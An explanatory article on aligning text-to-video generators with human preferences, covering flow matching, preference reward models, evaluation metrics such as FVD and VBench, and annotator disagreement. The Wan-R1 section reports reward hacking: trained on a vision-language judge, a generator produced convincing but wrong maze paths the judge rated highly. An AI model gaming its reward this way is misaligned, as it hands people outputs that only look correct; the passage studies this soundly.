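# Aligning text-to-video models with human preferences that are subjective and hard to write as an objective

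## What does it mean to align a text-to-video model with human preferences?

A text-to-video model, or generator, is a neural network that produces a short video from a written description, the prompt. Aligning such a model with human preferences means changing it after its main training so that people judge its videos to be better. The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment somewhat more broadly, as how well a model's behaviour meets the desired objectives once people use it. These objectives include following the prompt, keeping a character's face the same from frame to frame, making things move plausibly, producing attractive videos and avoiding harmful content. Alignment requires a separate step because the main training has a different goal.

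### From noise to video

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains, typically processing all the frames of a clip together. They do this on a compressed version of the video, called a latent. An encoder network turns each training video into a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open video model, describes an encoder that shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. This reduces an 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 pixels from about 224 million colour values to about 4.8 million numbers.

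*Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on its video models, describes how a model then generates a video. The program starts with a latent of pure noise, and a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A transformer (the type of network also used in language models) takes the noisy latent, the encoded prompt and a time t between 0 and 1. It outputs a velocity, which is a direction and rate of change for every number in the latent. The program moves the latent a small step along that velocity, runs the network again from the new position, and repeats until t reaches 1. The decoder then converts the result into a video.

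The network learns these velocities from real videos. For each training step, the program takes the latent of a real video, x₁, draws random noise of the same shape, x₀, picks a time t, and mixes the two:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The straight path from the noise to the video has a constant velocity, v = x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture x_t, the time and the prompt c, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction u:

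L = E ‖u(x_t, c, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here E is the average over videos, noise samples and times. This is the flow-matching loss. Wan uses it in this form, and Movie Gen's version differs only by a constant of 0.00001.

*PropFly* (2026), which builds on pretrained video models, and *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reverse these labels, writing x₀ for the video and x₁ for the noise. The velocity is still written x₁ − x₀, but it now points from the video to the noise, so generation follows it backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Older diffusion models, such as the one that *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned, predict the noise in the mixture instead of a velocity. Their loss is again a squared error against a target computed from a real video.

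### What the loss leaves out

The network cannot determine which video went into a given mixture, since many combinations of noise and video lead to the same point. The squared error is lowest if it predicts the average of all the velocities that pass through that point, and *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) defines the target this way, as a conditional expectation. At t = 0 the latent is pure noise, with no information about any video, so the best prediction points towards the mean of all training videos that fit the prompt. Later the latent resembles some videos more than others, and the average gives those videos more weight. Following these averages from start to finish carries the distribution of noise to the distribution of training data, which *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) states as the method's goal, so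 the result is not an average video.

A perfectly trained generator would therefore reproduce its training data in the same proportions. If nine in ten training clips of a dog on a beach were shaky phone footage, the generator with the lowest possible loss would produce shaky footage for nine in ten requests for that scene. Viewers may much prefer the steadier clips, but the loss has no term for that preference. Training also computes the loss on real videos mixed with noise, never on a finished video made by the generator, so the loss doesn't account for viewers' dislike of flaws in its output, such as a dog's legs merging in mid-stride.

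Li and colleagues contrast data likelihood with human utility. They write that pretrained models tend towards the "average" web video, with its motion blur, static scenes and careless composition. They also note a bias towards very small movements, because less motion leaves fewer chances for a visible mistake. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had already made the general point that training a diffusion model approximates likelihood, while most users care about something else, such as how good an image looks to a person.

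Developers, however, filter web video before training on it. Wan used classifiers for visual quality and motion quality to select millions of better clips, and Movie Gen finished training on videos chosen for their looks and movement. This selection brings in preferences by changing what the model imitates. But it works only where enough good footage exists and somebody can already rank it, and it gives the model no information about its own characteristic failures. Developers can also adjust the output during generation through guidance, which computes one velocity with the prompt and one without, then amplifies the difference by a chosen factor. PropFly credits guidance with better visual quality and a closer match to the text. With guidance, the output no longer exactly reproduces the proportions of the training data. But the chosen factor only controls how strongly the prompt influences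 the video, regardless of what viewers like.

### Scores from comparisons

Nobody simply writes a formula for what viewers like and trains a model on it, because human preferences "are subjective and challenging to formalize as objective functions", in the words of *LiFT* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fine-tuning video generators with human feedback. These two difficulties can occur separately. Almost everyone notices when a person's walk looks wrong, though hardly anyone could define a natural walk in terms of pixels. The number of cuts per minute is easy to compute, but people can disagree about how many they want.

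When an objective is hard to write down, developers can learn it from people's judgements. They generate videos and ask annotators to judge them. They then fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a video for a given prompt, and change the generator so that its videos earn higher predicted ratings. The approach owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with tasks whose goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". In its experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, people watched two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The annotators only had to recognise the better attempt, without performing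 or describing a backflip themselves, and a viewer who compares two generated videos is in much the same position.

Some projects, LiFT among them, collect ratings of single videos. Where annotators compare videos in pairs, the developers need an assumption that turns choices into scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each video a score r for its prompt, and makes the chance that a person prefers video A to video B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

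P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If 60 of 100 judgements favour A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the model, the odds equal e raised to the score gap, so the gap is ln 1.5 = 0.405. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives ln 9 = 2.197. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

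Under the formula, a unanimous choice would require an infinite gap between the two scores. Real annotators sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every video for one prompt changes no predicted choice, so scores cannot be compared across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift does not affect the next stage, because the original and shifted scores lead to the same best generator.

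### Higher scores, with an anchor

One could now train the generator for the highest predicted score and nothing else. The common objective adds a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before preference training:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

In this expression, x is a video that the generator p produces for prompt c, and p_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the generator's videos, of the logarithm of p(x|c)/p_ref(x|c). It is zero when the two models produce every video with the same probability, and it grows as the generator gives more probability to videos that the reference model rarely produces. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

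Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty on text for several reasons. The reward model learned from the original model's outputs, so its scores become less trustworthy as the outputs change. The penalty also preserves variety. In their experiments on writing style, annotators judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the original. They warned that training for a high style score without it would have led to incoherent text. The original model plays a similar role in video generation, since it holds nearly everything the system has learned about how scenes look and move, which a few thousand human judgements could not replace.

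The objective has an exact solution:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten in terms of p* as β·log Z(c) − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the generator p, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. The best generator therefore multiplies each video's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises exponentially with the video's score.

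To see what β does, suppose a prompt yields only two kinds of clip, A and B, and A scores 0.405 higher. That gap corresponds to a 60/40 split among annotators.

| β | Share of A if the reference model makes A half the time | Share of A if the reference model makes A 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 36.8% |

A large β leaves the generator almost unchanged. If β is 1 and the reference model makes A and B equally often, the trained generator makes A exactly as often as annotators chose it. If β is 0.1 instead, a modest majority for A nearly eliminates B. The last column shows that a well-liked kind of video stays rare if the reference model seldom made it and β is not small. A video with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any β, so in theory preference training can only change how often the generator makes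 videos it could already make.

We can't apply the solution directly because Z(c) is a sum over every possible video, so practical methods approximate it or avoid computing it. For example, Liu and colleagues derive several methods for flow-based video generators from this objective. LiFT instead anchors the model by continuing to train it on real videos.

### From language models to video

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach, previously used for robots and games, to language models. They used 5,000 human comparisons to tune a model to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the untuned model 86% of the time. Larger applications followed, and in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) trace ChatGPT back to one of them. Researchers then applied the approach to image generation. In 2023 Black and colleagues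 trained image generators on rewards that included a learned measure of aesthetic quality. Most alignment research is still about language models. Of the alignment papers that Liu, Shao and colleagues counted in January 2026, 93.5% dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models.

Video lagged behind because it had no reward model of its own. Yuan and colleagues considered a large dataset of human judgements on videos too expensive to collect, so for InstructVideo (December 2023) they applied a reward model for still images, trained on 430,000 pairs of pictures, to sampled frames. Others used similar methods in 2024. A score for single frames can reflect a blurred face, but Wang and colleagues object that it doesn't measure whether the movement between frames is continuous. By then some researchers had trained models on human ratings of whole videos, though mainly to evaluate generators.

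In December 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced LiFT, which used about 10,000 human annotations of generated videos to train a reward model and then the generator. They call it the first method to align a text-to-video model with human feedback, but that claim depends on a narrow definition. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, published by Liu and colleagues in January 2025, lists several concurrent efforts to train video generators on preferences or rewards, some of them with image-based scores. Liu and colleagues described this work as still in its infancy and blamed the lack of a reliable reward signal. Their dataset held 182,000 annotated comparisons of videos from twelve generators.

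## Why can nobody write down a formula for a good video?

Human judgements take time and money, and a formula that scored videos directly would need neither. Researchers have written several such formulas, mostly to compare generators. Training is more demanding than comparison because the formula must give a sensible score to each individual video, for any prompt a user might type.

### Distance from real footage

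One of the most common measures is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A program feeds each clip into I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, and keeps the network's output as a list of numbers, called features. For each set it then computes the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how widely they spread and how they vary together. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, give the formula as

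FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for the real videos, g for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance counts as better. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the one feature is camera steadiness on a scale from 0 to 10, and real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A generator with the same average and spread has a distance of 0. A generator whose clips average 8 with a standard deviation of 1 has a distance of 3² + 1² = 10, even though most viewers would probably prefer its steadier videos. FVD therefore measures resemblance to the data, which is also what the original training aimed for. It also scores a whole set of videos, so a developer cannot use it to decide which of two videos is better.

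This conflict also occurs in practice, at least for still images, where the equivalent measure is called FID. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) had the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 use more steps to turn noise into a picture. The results scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts how people would rate an image, but FID got worse. Two thirds of the deterioration lay along a single direction in the feature space, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The extra steps had made the pictures tidier than the reference photographs. Because ImageReward only predicts human ratings, the experiment doesn't settle which measure better matches viewers' preferences.

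FVD's second weakness is that it barely responds to bad movement. Ge and colleagues distorted real videos in two ways. They applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a clip in one version, and in the other they varied the distortion from frame to frame at the same severity, so that the picture wobbled. Single frames were about equally bad in both versions. Across six datasets, the wobble raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%. In one demonstration with slightly milder changing warps, the wobbling videos got the better FVD, 310.52 against 317.10, even though anyone watching would notice the damage.

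They also tested how far FVD could fall without any movement. They generated 16,384 clips from each of several models, froze every clip by repeating its first frame 16 times, and selected 2,048 of the frozen clips to lower the distance. The selection cut FVD by 32% to 55%. For one model trained on time-lapse footage of the sky, the selected frozen clips had an FVD of 115.55, compared with 157.13 for the same model's moving videos.

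Ge and colleagues trace the problem to I3D. A network can recognise the action "playing saxophone" by detecting the saxophone alone, so it can learn to ignore the musician's movements. When they instead used features from VideoMAE-v2, which was first trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, the same kind of selection lowered the distance by only 5% to 13%. Better features therefore fix much of the second weakness but not the first, because the distance still grows when a generator surpasses ordinary footage.

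### Frames and words

FVD also takes no account of the prompt. A common measure for that uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give similar vectors to an image and to a caption that describes it. A program converts the prompt and each of the T frames into vectors, takes the cosine of the angle between each frame and the prompt, and averages the results:

CLIP similarity = (1/T) · Σ cos(frame_t, prompt)

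A score averaged over frames doesn't depend on their order. If a clip shows a man sitting down, playing it backwards makes him stand up but doesn't change its score for the prompt "a man sits down". One well-chosen frame, repeated for five seconds, scores as high as the frame does alone. The measure can detect that the man is missing, but not that he does the wrong thing. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lists it with FVD among measures inconsistent with human judgement.

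### Sixteen scores instead of one

Huang and colleagues argued that a single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, and divided quality into 16 dimensions. Seven concern the video itself: subject consistency, background consistency, flicker, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, aesthetic quality, and faults such as blur or over-exposure. The other nine concern how well the video matches the prompt, including whether the requested objects, colours and actions appear.

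For subject consistency, a network called DINO converts each frame t into a vector d_t of length 1. The score compares every frame with the first frame and with the one just before it:

S = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½(d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t), summed from t = 2 to T

To measure motion smoothness, a program deletes every second frame, and a network built to raise the frame rate of videos reconstructs the missing frames from their neighbours. This assumes that things follow simple paths over such short times. The score is (255 − MAE)/255, where MAE is the average absolute difference between the reconstructed and original pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

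A frozen clip gets nearly full marks on both. All its vectors d_t are identical, so every product in the first formula is 1 and so is the score. Each missing frame looks just like its neighbours, so the reconstruction is almost perfect. Huang and colleagues noticed that some models produced static videos even for prompts that describe movement, and that these models gained an unfair advantage. They added the dynamic degree to expose this. A program estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames, averages the largest 5% of these movements, and classes the video as static or not. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that are not static. Their results for four models from 2022 and 2023 show the trade-off:

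| Model | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.19% | 96.47% | 42.22% |
| LaVie | 91.41% | 96.38% | 49.72% |
| ModelScope | 89.87% | 95.79% | 66.39% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.24% | 91.79% | 89.72% |

Models whose videos moved more scored lower on the other two dimensions. Part of this may reflect a real difference in quality, since movement is hard to generate well, but the formulas would give stiller videos higher scores even if every model were equally good at movement.

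To check the dimensions against human perception, Huang and colleagues had annotators compare videos from these four models on one dimension at a time. They calculated how often each model won according to the annotators and according to VBench, and report that the two win ratios were highly correlated in every dimension. However, each correlation rests on four points. A measure that ranked the models at random would match the human order one time in 24, and would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. *VBench-2.0* (2025), a successor with 18 new dimensions such as human anatomy and mechanics, also reports its agreement with people using win ratios of whole models.

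A measure can rank models correctly and still score single videos poorly. Suppose people prefer model A's video to model B's in all of 500 pairs, and a measure matches their preference only 55% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will still favor A in most of the pairs in about 99 of 100 such tests. That is accurate enough for a leaderboard, but a generator trained on the scores of single videos would get the wrong signal in 45% of cases.

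Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UVE*, tested how well measures agree with human preferences on individual pairs of videos. They collected clips from eight generators released in 2024, labelled which clip in each pair was better in a given respect, and discarded the pairs they were unsure about. A measure earned a point if it scored the preferred clip higher, with a separate rule for ties. The table gives the points per 100 comparisons for VBench's measures and random scores.

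| Aspect | VBench | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of motion | 87.8 | 48.8 |
| Aesthetic quality | 75.6 | 48.1 |
| Technical quality | 62.5 | 47.6 |
| Match with the prompt | 54.4 | 48.4 |
| Consistency of appearance | 54.0 | 48.6 |
| Naturalness of motion | 50.2 | 48.2 |

VBench's measures do well on how much a video moves, but hardly better than chance on whether it moves naturally. Close calls can't explain the poor results, because the annotators had removed them. Some of the gap between this test and VBench's own may come from the newer videos, and some probably comes from comparing single pairs of videos instead of whole models.

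### Four obstacles

People recognise some qualities that they cannot define. When three other annotators judged a sample of the UVE pairs for natural motion, they chose the original label 78.7% of the time, with four answers to choose from. So a formula would have something to capture, even if nobody has found one. VBench instead measures smoothness, which is easy to define. But a person who glides along a pavement without moving their legs moves smoothly but not naturally. A bouncing ball naturally changes direction abruptly when it hits the floor, and VBench's network would tend to get that moment wrong because it reconstructs missing frames from simple paths.

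Even with better measurements, video quality would still have several parts, and there is no agreement on how much of one makes up for a loss in another. For example, two hypothetical clips might each have scores for smoothness, consistency and motion, with motion measured by degree, whereas VBench only classifies a clip as static or moving.

| Clip | Smoothness | Consistency | Motion | Equal weights | Weights 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 |
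|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.687 | 0.936 |
| Moving | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.919 |

The moving clip scores much higher than the still clip under equal weights, but lower under the second set of weights. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when the weight on motion is about 0.073. Nothing in the two clips determines whether that weight should be above or below 0.073.

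VBench's official total score involves the same kind of choice. According to the documentation of the evaluation toolkit AISBench, the calculation first rescales each dimension to (raw − min)/(max − min), using a fixed minimum and maximum for that dimension. Dynamic degree then has a weight of 0.5, and every other dimension has a weight of 1. The total counts the average for video quality four times as heavily as the average for how well the video matches the prompt. As a result, dynamic degree makes up 6.2% of the total, while smoothness, flicker and the two kinds of consistency together make up 49.2%. Because the range for smoothness is narrow, a gain of one percentage point in raw smoothness raises the total as much as a gain of almost seven points in dynamic degree.

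These constants can change which model ranks higher. On the five dimensions that concern change over time, the official weights give LaVie 0.878 and VideoCrafter 0.856. If dynamic degree had a weight of 1 like the others, VideoCrafter would lead by 0.860 to 0.840. VBench's human data can't show which weights are right, because the annotators judged each dimension separately rather than weighing one against another. A generator trained on the official total could raise its score by producing videos with less motion.

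A developer could ask people which clip they prefer overall and fit the weights on the 16 measures to their answers. This is reasonable, but the developer would no longer be writing the objective by hand. The result would be a small reward model that keeps the faults of those measures.

Even with fitted weights, the third obstacle remains, because the right balance depends on the prompt. The still clip in the example may well be the better one if the prompt asks for a calm lake at dawn, but it fails if the prompt asks for a running dog, however sharp and consistent the dog looks. VBench avoids this problem by choosing about 100 prompts to suit each dimension it measures. It tests flicker on scenes without movement, and subject consistency on prompts in which something always moves. But users write their own prompts, so a training objective would need a rule for how much motion each prompt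 calls for. Many prompts leave this open, such as "a dog on a beach", which could mean a dog asleep on the sand or one chasing a ball.

Finally, standards change as generators improve. VBench assumed clips of about two seconds, and three of the first four models it tested already scored above 95% on raw smoothness. When most models score close to the maximum on a measure, it is little help in predicting which of them viewers will prefer. By 2025, VBench-2.0 was testing whether bodies have the right anatomy and whether materials behave as they should. Wang, Liu and colleagues say specialised evaluators are expensive to maintain partly because standards change often. Training evaluators on human ratings doesn't permanently solve this problem. In their test, VideoScore, which was trained on ratings of earlier videos, did worse than random scores on seven of eight aspects.

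### Requirements that a program can check

Some requirements can still be written as a formula. If a prompt specifies three dogs, a program can count them. If it specifies a shop sign with a certain name, text-recognition software can read the sign. VBench runs an object detector on each frame and reports the share of frames in which all the requested objects appear. Such detectors are trained networks and make mistakes, but the criterion for success is clear.

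Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rules of this kind as a training signal in *Wan-R1*. Their generator, a version of Wan, receives a picture of a maze and a text prompt, and has to make a video of a figure taking the best path to the goal. They started with a model that had already learned from demonstration videos. For each maze, they generated eight videos, scored them, and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average.

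To compute the score, a tracking program follows the figure through the video and compares its path with the known solution. The reward has three parts:

R = 0.3·EM + 0.5·PR + 0.2·MF

EM (exact match) is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. PR is the share of the path that the figure completes before its first mistake. MF (maze fidelity) measures how well the maze itself stays unchanged. If the figure goes wrong at the seventh of ten steps and MF is 0.95, the reward is 0.3·0 + 0.5·0.6 + 0.2·0.95 = 0.49. For a flawless path with the same MF, the reward is 0.99.

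The partial credit in PR gives the model something to learn from before it can solve a whole maze. The fidelity term closes a loophole, since the generator could otherwise improve its path score by removing walls in the later frames. The share of exactly correct paths changed as follows:

| Maze type | After demonstrations | After training with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 61.1% |
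| Irregular, with curved paths | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| Field with traps | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| Three-dimensional | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 4.2% | 30.6% |

Four of the five types improved, some greatly, but irregular mazes got worse. In Sokoban, maze fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0% even though the reward included it. The method also depended on the demonstrations. Without them, the model solved no regular maze exactly, because it rarely produced anything the rules could reward.

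For comparison, Liu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to assess whether the video solved the maze. Training on its scores lowered the generator's exact matches on regular mazes from 33.3% to 11.1%. The generator had learned to show a figure moving smoothly and purposefully along plausible but wrong paths. In one case, the vision-language model gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches and described it as free of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is fairly small, and a stronger model might have been harder to exploit.

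The rules had the advantage that a maze has a known solution. Even so, the researchers set the three weights by hand, and they concede that the best balance between an efficient path and a faithful picture may differ between environments. They also limit their claims to tasks with a strict definition of success. For "a dog running on a beach", a program could check for one dog, a beach and some movement, but many bad videos would pass.

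## How far do people disagree about videos, and why does that trouble the training methods?

Two people can watch the same two clips of a dog on a beach, understand the prompt the same way and still prefer different clips. A program can't check which of them is right, as it could check the best path through a maze. Preference training usually turns such judgements into one score per video, so its results depend on how often people disagree and why.

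### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It can mislead because people also agree by chance. Suppose annotators check videos for flicker and answer "none" for 90% of them. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would both say "none" 81% of the time and both report flicker 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the videos.

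Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. For each video, one works out the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three of four annotators answer "none", three of the six possible pairs agree, which is 50%. The average of these shares over all videos is P. The agreement expected by chance, P_e, is the sum of the squared shares of the answers, or 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the example. Then

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

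Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the flicker example, raw agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. When people choose between two videos in random order, chance agreement is only 50%, so raw agreement of 75% is enough for a kappa of 0.5.

Kappa treats all mismatches alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, a 4 and a 5 are nearly the same judgement, while a 1 and a 5 are opposites. Krippendorff's alpha takes the distance into account, and researchers can use it even if not every annotator rated every video:

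α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same video. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the dataset, whether or not they belong to the same video.

Alpha depends on which videos people rate, because D_e does. Suppose annotators disagree by the same amount on two collections, with a D_o of 0.5 for each. If the first mixes terrible and excellent clips, its D_e might be 4, which gives an alpha of 0.875. If the clips in the second are all about equally good, its D_e might be 1, which gives an alpha of 0.5.

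### Agreement on bad videos, disagreement on good ones

Most projects that collect preferences try to keep differences in taste small. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead records them, with the aim of choosing the most suitable generator for each user. Its dataset, TasteRoute-3K, holds 3,128 videos judged by four general annotators and five professional video creators. The videos came from a catalogue of 30 generator versions and were made for 394 requests, of which 274 were text alone and 120 also included a reference image.

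The annotators first attended a meeting on practical rules, such as what counts as garbled text, but Tam and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidance on taste. The annotators then marked each video as "reject", "borderline" or "accept" for its text, motion, realism of subjects and match with the prompt, and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. After that, they ranked up to six videos for the same request by personal preference, with ties allowed. In the introduction, they read that there was no correct answer and that they should choose the result they would rather receive.

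The researchers measured agreement on 19,338 comparisons. In each, two annotators judged the same pair of videos, and each preferred one of the two. The last column below gives the results on the kappa scale, with chance agreement at 50%.

| Pair of videos | Both annotators prefer the same one | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator rejected one of the videos | 83–85% | 0.66–0.70 |
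| Both acceptable, but one has a marked defect | 64–66% | 0.28–0.32 |
| Both clean, text-to-video | 57% | 0.14 |
| Both clean, image-to-video | 62% | 0.24 |

The annotators largely agreed about which videos were bad. But when both videos in a pair were free of faults, one person's choice did little to predict another's. The content of the prompt explained almost none of this disagreement. Of the 16 attributes that Tam and colleagues checked, only a request for a cartoon or 3D style clearly changed agreement on fault-free pairs, raising it by 18 points.

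Favourites differed even more. For a given request, the video that the other annotators liked best was also the remaining annotator's first choice in 34–55% of cases, compared with 19–28% for a random pick. In one case, three annotators found every video acceptable but each had a different favourite, and the video with the best overall result was second on all three lists. That video may be a good compromise for a product that has to show everyone the same one, but when a service makes a new video for each customer, the same compromise means that nobody gets their first choice.

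Only 58% of the requests had a single overall winner. In 7%, the majority preferences formed a cycle, in which the first video beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

These results come from only nine people, who cannot represent the users of a video generator. The 19,338 comparisons are also far from independent, because the same pair of videos is counted once for every two people who judged it. Where three annotators ranked a set of videos, as in both cases that the paper illustrates, "the others" are only two people, and their favourite is an unreliable estimate of what a wider public likes. Tam and colleagues also gave priority to comparing generators with similar rankings, which produces more close calls than a random selection would. A different panel could well change every number in the table. The fall in agreement from bad videos to good ones is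 harder to blame on the panel, because the same nine people judged both.

### What lies behind higher figures

Other studies report much higher agreement, but they asked different questions and often removed some of the disagreement. For UVE, their test of automatic measures, Wang and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves and discarded those they were unsure about, to minimise subjectivity. Three other people then labelled a sample of 50 pairs per aspect, and Fleiss' kappa for all four sets of labels was 0.803. If people used the four possible answers equally often, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 85%.

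Dropping the doubtful pairs can account for a large difference in measured agreement. Suppose people agree 90% of the time on 50 obvious pairs and 50% of the time on another 50 that divide them evenly. Agreement over all the pairs is 70%, a kappa of 0.4. Without the difficult half, it is 90%, a kappa of 0.8, even though the individual judgments are unchanged. The selection makes sense for UVE, since a test of automatic measures needs answers that are clearly right. But a reward model also has to score the videos that people find hard to tell apart.

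Training the annotators has a similar effect. For *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 15 people score videos from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match with the prompt and physical plausibility. The annotators first studied examples and scored pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos, with feedback from reviewers. The reviewers then checked 10–20% of the main data and sent inconsistent work back for revision. In two trials of 30 videos each, alpha was 0.91 to 0.92 for visual quality and 0.78 to 0.83 for the other two criteria.

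He and colleagues also report that in 80–97% of cases all the scores for a video lay within one point of each other. Two scores picked at random from 1 to 5 are that close 52% of the time, so this criterion is not very strict. The high alpha may also partly reflect the choice of videos. They come from generators ranging from crude early ones to recent commercial ones, deliberately mixed for each prompt. If the trials had the same mix, D_e was large, and a given amount of disagreement lowered alpha only a little. Tam and colleagues' clean pairs lack this contrast between good and bad videos.

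Annotators learn from reviewers' feedback to spot unstable brightness or a missing action, but they also learn the reviewers' standards. High agreement after this training shows that annotators can apply a shared standard, but they may not have held it beforehand, and the generator's future users won't have been trained.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GAIA*, put more effort into choosing their raters. They recruited 54 people to judge how well 9,180 generated videos showed actions such as shaking hands or riding a bike. The raters gave scores from 0 to 100 for the quality of the person or object performing the action, the completeness of the action, and the action's interaction with the scene. To take part, they had to score test videos closely enough to how experts had. Every session included ten more test videos, and only raters whose scores on these correlated strongly with the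 experts' could continue, which left 48. They then removed five people who had given the same rating more than 40% of the time. Even after this screening, alpha was only 0.62 to 0.68.

Simpler questions don't guarantee agreement either. *VideoWeaver* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI agents that assemble long videos from several clips. It used yes-or-no questions because people may draw the line between "slightly coherent" and "moderately coherent" in different places. Three annotators answered these questions for 200 cases, and all three gave the same answer 67% of the time. On average, any two of them agreed 78% of the time (0.67 + 0.33/3), because one of the three pairs still agrees when the annotators split two to one.

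The 67% agreement between people covers very different questions. Anyone can check whether the agent merged its clips into one film, but judging whether a plot makes sense or a character stays the same is harder. An automated judge matched the human answers 99.5% of the time on merging and 67.8% on the consistency of characters and scenes. People probably agreed with each other more on merging too, in which case the 67% overstates their agreement on questions that call for judgement.

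Some preference data involves no direct comparison between videos. For *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of whether generators predict events correctly, Wu, Cui and colleagues had 15 trained annotators rate each video from 1 to 5 for reasoning, consistency over time and beauty. They weighted these ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and derived preferences from the totals. They filtered the pairs by difference in score and labelled pairs that differed by less than 0.1 as ties.

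Suppose an annotator gives one video 5, 4 and 3 on these criteria and another 3, 4 and 5. The totals are 4.1 and 3.9, so the dataset records a preference for the first video. If this annotator cares most about beauty and would swap the weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the totals become 3.9 and 4.1, and the second video wins. Labels that use fixed weights therefore capture none of the disagreement between people about what matters most in a video.

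An agreement figure depends on the videos, the question, the annotators' training and the filtering, as well as on people's opinions. The high and low figures are compatible because people agree well when they look for a defined fault, especially after training, and poorly when they choose between good videos by taste. Preference training needs both kinds of judgement, but as generators improve and obvious faults become rarer, more of the comparisons will depend on taste.

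### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

A developer who finds low agreement needs to know why. Some annotators carelessly click through without watching or press the wrong button, as the five people whom Chen and colleagues removed may have done. If such mistakes favour no particular video, they cancel out as votes accumulate, and the majority answer becomes more reliable.

Annotators may also have understood the question differently. Asked which video is "better", one person thinks of sharpness and another of believable movement. When Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025) prepared a study with 200 participants for *WorldScore*, people in a preliminary test often struggled to tell aesthetic quality (roughly, how attractive a picture is) from perceptual quality (roughly, how free of flaws it is), and gave nearly the same answers for both. The researchers therefore asked only which video had higher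 quality, which let each participant decide what quality meant. An open prompt such as "a dog on a beach" can cause the same trouble, because annotators who imagine different scenes are judging against different requests. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, so the developer has to ask a clearer question or write a clearer prompt.

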